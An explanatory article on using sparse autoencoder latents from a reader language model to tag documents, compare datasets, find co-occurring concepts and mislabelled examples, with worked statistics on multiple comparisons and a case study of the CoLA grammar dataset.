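# Using sparse autoencoder latents to find dataset problems and discover concepts without labels

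## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and how does it tag a document?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal numbers of a larger neural network from a few active units out of many thousands. The units are called latents, and the full set of them is the SAE's dictionary. Many latents respond to a single recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of dogs, a question, or a line of French. Since about 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly to study what goes on inside them. The latents can also be used to study text. Running a language model over a collection of documents and recording which latents respond to each one gives every document a set of tags that nobody specified in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these tags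 to compare datasets and to look for strange correlations in training data.

### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the token and the text before it. One could try to interpret an activation one number at a time. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, so this would be easy if one neuron stood for dogs and another for legal language.

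A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. Two concepts can then share neurons with little interference, provided they rarely occur together. If this is right, finding the concepts means finding these directions, and there are more of them than there are neurons.

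During 2026 several researchers challenged this account. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic mixed neurons of one early image model, and blames the model's architecture and weak tools instead. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in one open language model have a single or dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models and found that bigger models use a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number of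 them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is less relevant to tagging than it might seem, because it concerns what a neuron adds to the model's output. A tag depends on what makes the unit fire, and a neuron can still fire on unrelated inputs. On that point, the older evidence favours SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, described both kinds of unit by the same procedure, and the SAE latents scored well above neurons, even when only the most active neurons counted. Their comparison predates the newer neuron descriptions, so neurons may also make decent tags.

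### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into latent values, and the decoder turns the latent values back into an approximate activation. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ holds the values of the $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has $n$ rows, one for each latent, and $d$ columns. $W_{dec}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns. The vector $b$ holds $d$ learned offsets, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and $b_{enc}$ holds a separate offset for each latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

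Row $i$ of the encoder measures how far the activation points in a particular direction. If the result is above zero, latent $i$ fires with strength $z_i$. Column $i$ of the decoder is also a direction, and latent $i$ adds $z_i$ times that direction to the reconstruction.

With more latents than input numbers, copying $x$ would be easy and would teach nobody anything. The constraint that makes the exercise worthwhile is sparsity: only a few latents may fire at a time. One way to impose it is a penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

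$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the $d$ numbers. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times $\lambda$, a constant the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also shrinks the latent values. Suppose an activation, after subtracting the offsets, is exactly $a$ times the direction of one latent, and that direction has length 1. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent's value is too low by $\lambda/2$ whenever it fires. Training could also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by making the latent values tiny and the decoder columns huge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each latent's value by the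 length of its decoder column inside the penalty.

TopK is the other way to force sparsity. It drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent values for each activation, setting the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, and no L1 penalty shrinks their values. Gao and colleagues found that TopK also reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at the same sparsity. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a current variant, BatchTopK, which keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a document's tags don't depend on which other documents are in its batch.

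Dictionaries of latents vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues turned the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they studied most closely. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, which is under one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. But 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead. They never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which makes them useless as tags. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead.

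### Where the concepts come from

Training needs only activations, not labels, and neither loss specifies which concepts the latents should represent. The hope is that a collection of texts spans many concepts while each passage contains only a few, so that the best way to rebuild activations from a few latents is to have latents that match recurring concepts. No theorem guarantees this, but it works surprisingly often. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists examples: a latent for "Protests or actions of dissent" in news headlines, one for complaints about inaction in speeches to the US Congress, and a "Byzantine Empire" latent from a general text collection that fires on English, French and Spanish passages.

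They contrast this with concept bottleneck models, networks whose units also stand for concepts, but where an expert or a language model has to choose the concepts before training. A probe has the same requirement. A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that takes an activation and predicts one given label:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + c)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $c$ come from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Someone who wants a probe for sarcasm must already have thought of sarcasm and collected examples of it.

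Probes can also show whether an SAE has learned familiar concepts without being given labels. Gao and colleagues took 61 two-way classification tasks, fitted a separate probe to each latent for each task, and kept the best one. On GPT-4 dictionaries, these one-latent probes improved as SAE training went on, although the training never used the tasks' labels. They also beat probes fitted to single dimensions of the raw activations. This check covers only concepts that people chose in advance.

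### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent has a number, such as 4,217, but no label. To find out what it responds to, researchers look at texts that activate it. Nobody can do this by hand for a million latents, so researchers have a language model do it.

To label a latent, Jiang and colleagues give the model ten random passages in which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten in which it does not. They ask for the most specific property that the first group has and the second lacks, and use the answer, such as "mentions of dogs", as the label. They based this procedure on the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, who used 40 snippets of 32 tokens each in which the latent fired and put the cost at $200 for a million latents.

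The label depends a good deal on which snippets the language model is shown. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest firings are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. A language model shown only the strongest examples will write "Golden Gate Bridge" and miss the rest. Paulo and colleagues found this to be a general pattern. Labels based on the top examples were precise but too narrow, while those based on examples from the whole range of strengths could become too broad to mean much.

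So a label is a guess, and it needs a test on texts that played no part in writing it. How well it predicts when the latent fires is its fidelity. There are several ways to measure this, and all of them hand the label to a second language model, the scorer:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In detection, the scorer says which whole passages fire the latent.
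- In fuzzing, the scorer sorts passages whose marked tokens really did fire the latent from passages with the wrong tokens marked.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection as an AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is guessing. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection both cost a fraction of what simulation does.

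Such a test must include passages on which the latent does not fire. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well under an older method because it covers every true case, but it also covers thousands of sentences on which the latent stays at zero. Even a test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage makes a label look better than it is. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and its label wrongly fits 1% of the others. The AUC could be close to perfect, but about a hundred passages would fit the label for every one on which the latent fires.

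A more demanding approach is to treat the label as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model writes new texts that should activate the latent, texts that should not, and borderline cases. It then runs them through the SAE and uses the results to revise the label, for three rounds by default. Some of the final labels are still vague or clearly wrong.

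### From tokens to tags

A token-level SAE yields one value per latent per token, which for a page of text means hundreds of vectors. Jiang and colleagues reduce them to one by taking each latent's maximum:

$$v_i = \max_t z_{i,t}$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is the value of latent $i$ on token $t$, and $v_i$ is its highest value anywhere in the document. The vector of all $v_i$ is the document's SAE embedding. For tagging, a second step records only whether each latent fired, so its tag is 1 if $v_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

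A small invented case shows the steps. Take three documents:

- A: "My dog will not eat. What should I do?"
- B: "The vet said the puppy is fine."
- C: "What is 12 times 9?"

The dictionary has four latents, with the labels "dogs", "asks a question", "animal health" and "arithmetic". In document A the dogs latent has the value 6.1 on "dog" and zero elsewhere. The question latent has 2.5 on "What" and 4.0 on the question mark, so its maximum is 4.0. The animal-health latent fires weakly, at 0.8, on "eat". With the other two documents treated the same way, the result is:

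| Document | Dogs | Asks a question | Animal health | Arithmetic | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| B | 4.7 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 5.9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

A and B share a subject, while A and C both ask a question, a similarity that sorting by subject would miss. Each column can also act as a classifier. Suppose someone wants to find the documents that ask a question. The question latent is higher on A and C (4.0 and 4.4) than on B (0), so it ranks both pairs correctly and has an AUC of 1. The dogs latent is higher on A than on B but lower on C, so it ranks only one of the two pairs correctly and has an AUC of 0.5.

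The example also shows that the reduction discards how strongly a latent fired. Document A gets the animal-health tag from a single activation of 0.8, just as B does with 5.2, even though Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations fit a latent's label less well than strong ones. The reduction also discards word order and repetition. Taking the maximum keeps a concept that occurs in only one sentence of a long document, where an average would dilute it almost to nothing, but it also gives long documents more chances to get a spurious tag.

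### SAEs on whole-text embeddings

Some researchers give the SAE one vector for the whole document as its $x$, instead of one per token, so they don't need to pool latent activations across tokens. The vector comes from a text-embedding model, which search engines use to find documents with similar meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the method turns each document embedding into one sparse vector, then labels each latent by comparing the documents that activate it most strongly with documents on which it is zero.

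Training an SAE on document embeddings takes much less compute, because there is one vector per document instead of one per token. This makes it practical to train a new SAE on the dataset under study. The latents may also be easier to describe. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for them than for latents from SAEs trained on language model activations. However, unlike token-level latents, they don't show which words activated them, which makes it much harder to find out why a document got an odd tag.

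Token-level latents also seem better at detecting what a text does, rather than what it is about. Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary text embeddings returned a document discussing repetitive loops, while their token-level latents returned one that was stuck repeating a French phrase. They did not run this search with an SAE trained on text embeddings, but such an SAE takes only the embedding as input, so its latents cannot represent a property that the embedding leaves out.

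### One reader model for any text

To study a language model with an SAE, researchers need one trained on that model, but they can use the same SAE to tag text from any source. An activation depends on the tokens and on the weights of the model that processes them, not on who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues call this processing model the reader model. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE on its 50th layer. They ran it on answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models without needing access to those models' internals. They could process a tweet or a court ruling in the same way.

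Every text is tagged with the same dictionary, so a tag means the same thing in each collection and the counts are comparable. The tags describe only the text. If a latent for hedging fires on an answer by Grok-4, the answer contains something that Llama represents as hedging, but we don't learn what Grok-4 computed while writing it.

The choice of SAE also affects which concepts can be found. This SAE was trained on a million chatbot conversations, and searches with it worked better on chat answers and similar text than on text less like chat. It has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521. They suspect the rest were missing because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful content. Those latents would be especially useful for finding harmful material in a dataset.

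## Which calculations turn latents into findings about a dataset?

Tagging a collection produces a table with one row per document and one column per latent, which can mean 65,536 columns. Nobody can read a table like that. Researchers instead compute a score for every latent, look closely at the few that score highest, and then try to find out whether the pattern is real. Details vary, but the work usually goes like this:

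1. Tag the documents, after setting some of them aside for later.
2. Rank the latents with a formula that suits the question.
3. Read documents in which the top latents fire, and some in which they don't.
4. State a hypothesis in ordinary words, so that someone could check it without an SAE.
5. Check it on documents that played no part in the ranking.
6. Repair the dataset, or record the finding.

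Step 3 often includes writing new labels for the latents, because a label written for one collection may fit another badly. Jiang and colleagues relabel their top latents using the documents under study, as does Carlson (2025) in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, a framework for economists who work with material such as open-ended survey answers. In step 6, a repair may mean correcting labels, deleting documents, or adding documents that break an unwanted link. A record should include how many latents the researcher searched, since the strength of the evidence depends on that number.

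### Comparing two groups of documents

Suppose the documents come in two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents by the difference in mean activation between the classes:

$$D_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} v_{j,i} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} v_{j,i}\right|$$

$T_1$ and $T_0$ are the sets of documents in the two classes, and $v_{j,i}$ is the value of latent $i$ in document $j$. The paper uses the value at the last token, but the formula works equally well with the maximum over all tokens.

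This score favours latents with large activations. If one latent fires at strength 1 in 90% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail, its mean activations in the two classes differ by 0.8. If another fires at strength 20 in 10% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail, its means differ by 1.0, so it ranks higher even though it separates the classes much less well.

Replacing each value with its 0-or-1 tag removes the problem. The score then becomes a difference in firing frequency, which Jiang and colleagues use to compare whole datasets:

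$$F_i = f_i(A) - f_i(B)$$

The frequency $f_i(A)$ is the share of documents in dataset $A$ in which latent $i$ fires. To find what sets $A$ apart from several other datasets, the researchers take $f_i(A)$ and subtract the latent's highest frequency in any of the others. They keep at most 200 latents, all with a difference above 0.03, and have a language model condense them into no more than ten hypotheses.

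The cutoff excludes rare properties. A latent that fires in 2% of one dataset and 0.1% of the other is twenty times as common in the first, but the difference is only 0.019. Document length can also distort the comparison, because longer documents get more tags, which makes many latents more frequent in whichever dataset has the longer texts. Cutting the documents to similar lengths first is a sensible precaution.

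### Finding pairs of latents

With a single dataset and no labels, there is nothing to compare, but one can still ask which concepts occur together more often than they should. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire. For example, latent A might fire in 50 of 1,000 documents, latent B in 40, and both in 30. If they fired independently, we would expect both to fire in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the documents, or two. The actual count is 15 times that, so the NPMI is ln(15)/−ln(0.03) = 2.71/3.51 ≈ 0.77.

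The score is 1 if the latents only ever fire together, 0 if they are unrelated, and close to −1 if they almost never fire together. Without the division, rare pairs would dominate. Two latents that always fire together would score 0.69 if they fired in half of the 1,000 documents, and 6.9 if they fired in just one. NPMI gives both pairs a 1. But a single shared document is weak evidence of a link, so it makes sense to also require a minimum number of shared documents.

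Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the larger of the two conditional frequencies. In the example, A fires in 30 of the 40 documents where B fires, so the score is 0.75. This measure is easier to interpret, but it ignores how common each latent is, so a latent that fires in 90% of documents will score about 0.9 with almost any other latent.

Most pairs of latents with a high NPMI are uninteresting. For example, "dog" and "pet" occur together because of what the words mean. Jiang and colleagues therefore convert the labels to text embeddings and keep only pairs whose labels have low similarity. In one setting on real data, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. They also drop latents with purely syntactic labels, and pairs that mostly fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, because such a pair is often one concept under two badly chosen labels.

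The filter is limited by the quality of the labels, and it can discard correlations worth knowing about. If nearly every nurse in a dataset is a woman, for example, the labels "nurses" and "women" might be similar enough for the filter to discard the pair.

### Predicting an outcome

Sometimes each text comes with an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. One could score latents one at a time, but dictionaries contain many overlapping latents, and the top ten might all stand for roughly the same thing. Lasso, a form of regression that uses few predictors, considers them together. Movva and colleagues minimise

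$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - V\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ documents, $V$ is the table of latent values, and $\beta$ has one coefficient per latent. The L1 penalty, familiar from SAE training, here sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that leaves exactly as many as the number of hypotheses they want. For a yes-or-no outcome, they use logistic regression with the same penalty.

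When two latents are near-duplicates, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. So a latent with a zero coefficient may still be related to the outcome.

A simpler measure is the separation score, the difference in average outcome between documents in which a latent fires and those in which it doesn't:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

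The finding that people will read is the label, though, and no label matches its latent perfectly. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when a document fits the label. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of documents fitting the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of documents activating the latent that fit the label. For example, suppose a latent activates in 5% of documents and has a separation score of 0.30, and its label has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85. The subtracted term is about 0.16, so the label's separation score must be at least 0.14. With a recall of 0.60, the bound would guarantee nothing, although the label might still have a high separation score.

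### Listing disagreements

If the labels in the dataset are themselves in doubt, a researcher can look for the documents where a latent and the label disagree. This needs a latent that matches what the dataset's label is supposed to mean. For a class called "asks a question", one would take the question latent and make two lists:

- documents labelled "no question" in which the latent fires, strongest first
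- documents labelled "question" in which it never fires

A person then reads the ranked cases from the top. Each may be a wrong label, an error in the latent's activation, or a sign that the latent's concept is a little broader or narrower than the class. The ranking doesn't show which of these is true, but it leaves fewer cases to read.

### A high score describes the texts, not the reader model

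All these scores measure association in a collection of texts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores do not in general determine how changing a top latent inside the model would affect the model's behaviour, because ordinary texts don't show how the model responds to activations they never produce.

In one example, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This matters when someone uses the same ranking to choose latents for editing a model, but it doesn't undermine a claim that two datasets differ in how often they contain questions.

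### How many findings would chance produce?

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. With a threshold of 0.05, testing 65,536 latents gives about 3,277 false alarms if there are no real effects. Testing every pair of those latents, about 2.1 billion in total, would give over 100 million. Reading the examples does little to catch these false alarms, because a latent that differs between two datasets by luck may still stand for a real concept, so its label will look as sensible as that of a true finding.

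Even when some effects are real, most of the flagged concepts can be false positives. In an illustration by Carlson, an experiment truly affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the test catches all 100, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so 83% of the 595 "significant" concepts are false positives.

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000076 for 65,536 latents, and about 0.00000000002 for all pairs of those latents. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however the latents are related to each other. But weaker real effects then fail to pass the threshold, especially in collections of a few hundred texts.

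Holding out part of the dataset allows a much less strict correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers search the whole dictionary using one part of the data, then test only the resulting hypotheses on the held-out part. Movva and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses per dataset this way, so their Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Across three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, so the test covered the written hypothesis and not just the latent behind it.

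Holding out part of the data only works if that part isn't used to make any choices. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that if you train probes on many SAEs and pick the one with the best test score, the test data is no longer held out, so they chose using separate validation data. A random split also doesn't protect against quirks in how the texts were collected, because both parts will contain them. That is a problem for claims about the world beyond the dataset, but it helps an auditor looking for such quirks, because the held-out part can confirm them.

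Jiang and colleagues address a different error with an LLM judge, a language model asked whether a text has a stated property. The judge checks every document for each hypothesized property, and they recompute the frequency difference from its answers. For pairs of latents, they relabel each latent, have the judge look for both concepts, and recompute the NPMI.

These checks catch bad labels, but not differences due to chance if the judge reads the same documents that produced the ranking, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' dataset comparisons. They counted a hypothesis as valid if the judged difference was above one percentage point. With 1,000 answers per model and a property found in a tenth of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap just above that threshold, but it could not produce their largest gaps, which were above 40 points.

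### Tolerating a few errors

For exploratory work, avoiding even a single false alarm may be too strict. Carlson's method instead limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries to 5%, where the researcher picks $k$ beforehand. It works by simulating what chance would do:

1. Compute a test statistic for every latent, such as the difference between the treated and untreated groups.
2. Draw a random number for each respondent and multiply that respondent's deviations from the average by it, using the same number for all latents.
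3. Recompute every statistic from these scrambled values and note the $k$-th largest.
4. Repeat many times, and take the value that the $k$-th largest exceeds in only 5% of the runs as the threshold.

Using one random number per respondent preserves the correlations among latents, so the threshold doesn't have to allow for the worst case, as Bonferroni's does. There can be $k$ false discoveries only if the $k$-th largest chance result passes the threshold. The full method then retests the remaining latents, taking its earlier discoveries into account. Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even with far more latents than respondents, provided $k$ is small.

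Carlson applied this to an earlier survey experiment on inflation, with 758 respondents and 5,420 usable latents. Some respondents had read an expert text blaming inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and a day later they explained inflation in their own words. The method found 162 latents affected by the text with $k=5$ and 106 with $k=1$, while Bonferroni found 97. Most of the gain over Bonferroni came from accepting up to four errors, and little came from the simulation. The stricter settings missed some effects that the original study's 16 hand-coded explanations also missed.

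Many of the 162 latents concern demand or spending, so they are not 162 separate findings. The guarantee covers the latents but not their labels. Carlson scores the labels on held-out answers and displays those with an accuracy above 0.75. Accuracy is a weak test for rare concepts, because if a latent fires in 2% of answers, a label that fits no answers is still 98% accurate. Precision and recall, which Carlson also defines, would reveal that such a label is bad.

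A placebo test can check the whole procedure. Carlson recommends randomly assigning respondents to fake treatment groups and rerunning the analysis, so that any discovery must be false. Similarly, shuffling the class labels and ranking the latents again shows how high the top scores get by chance.

Knockoffs offer another way to limit errors. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, builds a fake copy of each latent that imitates its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the outcome. A regression then receives the originals and the copies together. A latent's score is

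$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

where $\tilde{\beta}_i$ is the coefficient of the copy. For a latent with no real effect, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are luck. Enkhbayar set the cutoff to allow a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that on average no more than a tenth of the selected latents should be false. On 4,096 sentences from film reviews, 129 of 512 latents passed.

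The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. The method for making the copies also assumes that latent values roughly follow a bell curve, but they don't, because most are zero. Enkhbayar had to start from the 512 most active of 32,768 latents because the method needs more documents than latents. This is a serious limitation for finding dataset problems, since an odd pattern may well involve a rare latent.

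### When pooling hides or reverses a pattern

A difference can survive all of these tests and still mislead. Imagine a latent for caveats and 2,000 answers that users rated as good or bad:

| Topic | Rated good, with caveat | Rated good, without caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Programming | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

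Within each topic, answers with a caveat are rated 10 points higher than answers without one. In the pooled data they are rated 20 points lower, because caveats are common in medicine, where ratings are low anyway. This is Simpson's paradox, and more data won't fix it. An effect can also run in opposite directions in two groups of similar size, in which case it cancels out and does not appear in the ranking.

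The remedy is to condition on a covariate, a known attribute of each document such as its topic, source or date. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* builds this into the Lasso step in two ways. One, the demeaned-reweighted Lasso, subtracts the group average from every latent value and every outcome:

$$\tilde{v}_{j,i} = v_{j,i} - \bar{v}_i^{(g_j)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_j = y_j - \bar{y}^{(g_j)}$$

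Here $g_j$ is the group of document $j$. The regression then uses only differences within groups, and in the table above it would associate caveats with better ratings. Documents from small groups get a larger weight so that large groups don't dominate the fit.

This fails if the effect changes direction between groups, because averaging still cancels it. For that case, the interaction Lasso adds columns to the table, each the product of a latent and a covariate. A latent can then have one coefficient overall and another that applies only to a subset, such as speeches before 2011. The latent ranks high if either coefficient is large.

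The researchers tested both versions on summaries of US bills in which they had planted known differences. They measured how well each method recovered those differences using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When the relevant topics were rare, the demeaned-reweighted version scored 0.53, against 0.23 for ordinary Lasso and 0.21 for the interaction version. When the planted differences reversed over time, the interaction version scored 0.58, against 0.36 for ordinary Lasso and 0.34 for the demeaned-reweighted version. Neither version is a safe default, so it helps to look at the separate groups before choosing.

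Evidence from real data is limited. On speeches from Congress and transcripts of maths lessons, experts rated hypotheses found only by the demeaned-reweighted version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, against 2.5 for those found only by ordinary Lasso. But there were only five such hypotheses from each version, and two experts per dataset. The demeaned-reweighted version also depends on the researcher knowing which covariates matter. It can't correct for unrecorded covariates, and very fine groups contain too few documents to compare.

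Someone checking the data before training needs to see the caveat pattern both in the pooled ratings and within each topic. Even if the pattern is only a by-product of mixing two topics, a model trained on the pooled ratings may learn that caveats are bad. A researcher studying what users like should remove such a by-product by conditioning on topic.

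## Can latents find examples that are labelled wrongly?

Most of the evidence comes from CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of 10,657 English sentences for testing whether language models know grammar. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected the sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers for *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, and kept the original writers' judgments as labels wherever they could. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable. The rest have a fault in their form ("Maryann should leaving"), structure or meaning. For example, "Kim persuaded it to rain" is unacceptable because weather can't be persuaded. Breaking a rule taught at school, such as not ending a sentence with a preposition, doesn't make a sentence unacceptable.

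### One latent and the linguists' labels

Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, over these sentences. Latent 369585, from an SAE with about a million latents, appeared to fire on ungrammatical text. Its AUC on the CoLA labels was 0.76, which is mediocre for a classifier. But when the researchers read sentences where the latent fired and the label was "acceptable", many looked ungrammatical to them. These five had the strongest activations:

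- "I don't remember what all I said?" (23.09)
- "Aphrodite said he would free the animals and free the animals he will" (15.87)
- "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." (14.92)
- "An example of these substances be tobacco." (14.85)
- "He will can go" (14.43)

The last two do look like mistakes. But the sentences about Aphrodite and Gilgamesh are probably fine, because they use a slightly literary construction that moves the verb phrase to the front, as in "she said she would win, and win she did". The first sentence has an odd question mark, but "what all" is normal in some dialects.

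The opposite list, sentences labelled unacceptable where the latent did not indicate a problem, is less promising. Kantamneni and Engels printed some examples in an earlier blog post and thought that some of them looked grammatical. But the examples include "They persuaded it to rain", which is almost identical to Warstadt and colleagues' example of an error of meaning, and "The bear sniff", which has a plain agreement error. Both labels are right, and the latent missed the errors. The latent only partly matches CoLA's idea of unacceptability, because it misses some real errors and flags some unusual but correct word orders.

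### A vote by three language models

To check their suspicion about the labels, Kantamneni and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and treated the majority answer as the correct label. It disagreed with 25% of the CoLA labels. Warstadt and colleagues had earlier asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 sentences, and the students' majority answer disagreed with 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attributed about two of those 13 percentage points to errors in extracting text from PDFs, and the other eleven to missing context or differences of dialect.

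The gap between 13% and 25% is too large to be chance, even though the smaller sample has only 200 sentences. If the two samples are comparable, the language models must have disagreed with the students' majority on at least 12% of sentences, because each verdict is either yes or no. So at least some of the 25% reflects a difference between the judges, not just bad labels.

The prompt may be part of the reason. When asked only about acceptability, the language models accepted sentences that lacked a full stop, which Subhash and Josh considered a basic mistake, so they changed the prompt to require correct punctuation and grammar. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the wording. But CoLA isn't meant to cover punctuation errors. "He will can go" has no full stop in the dataset, so a judge following this prompt had to reject it regardless of its grammar.

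A more serious objection is that the judges and the latent may make the same mistakes. The judges voted to reject all five sentences above, including the one about Gilgamesh. Both the latent and the judges come from language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it would not be surprising if they all treated rare constructions, which linguists often write about, as errors. If this is what happened, agreement between the latent and the vote is weak evidence that a label is wrong. A better test would be to show linguists the flagged sentences mixed with unflagged ones.

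People also disagree with linguists' labels. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, found that a majority vote of ordinary annotators matched the labels on only 79.5% of 200 sentences from the main part of the dataset. In another part, it deleted all 380 sentences where the vote and the label conflicted. Deleting them takes little work, but it doesn't establish whether the vote or the label was right.

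### How many of the flags are real errors?

Kantamneni and colleagues then compared three classifiers: the single latent, a probe on 128 latents, and logistic regression on the raw activations. They fitted all three to the original CoLA labels and tested them on held-out sentences, using the vote as the correct answer. All three were about 75% accurate, roughly the same as the original labels. On the sentences whose original labels disagreed with the vote, the single latent was the most accurate, the 128-latent probe was second, and logistic regression was much less accurate than either.

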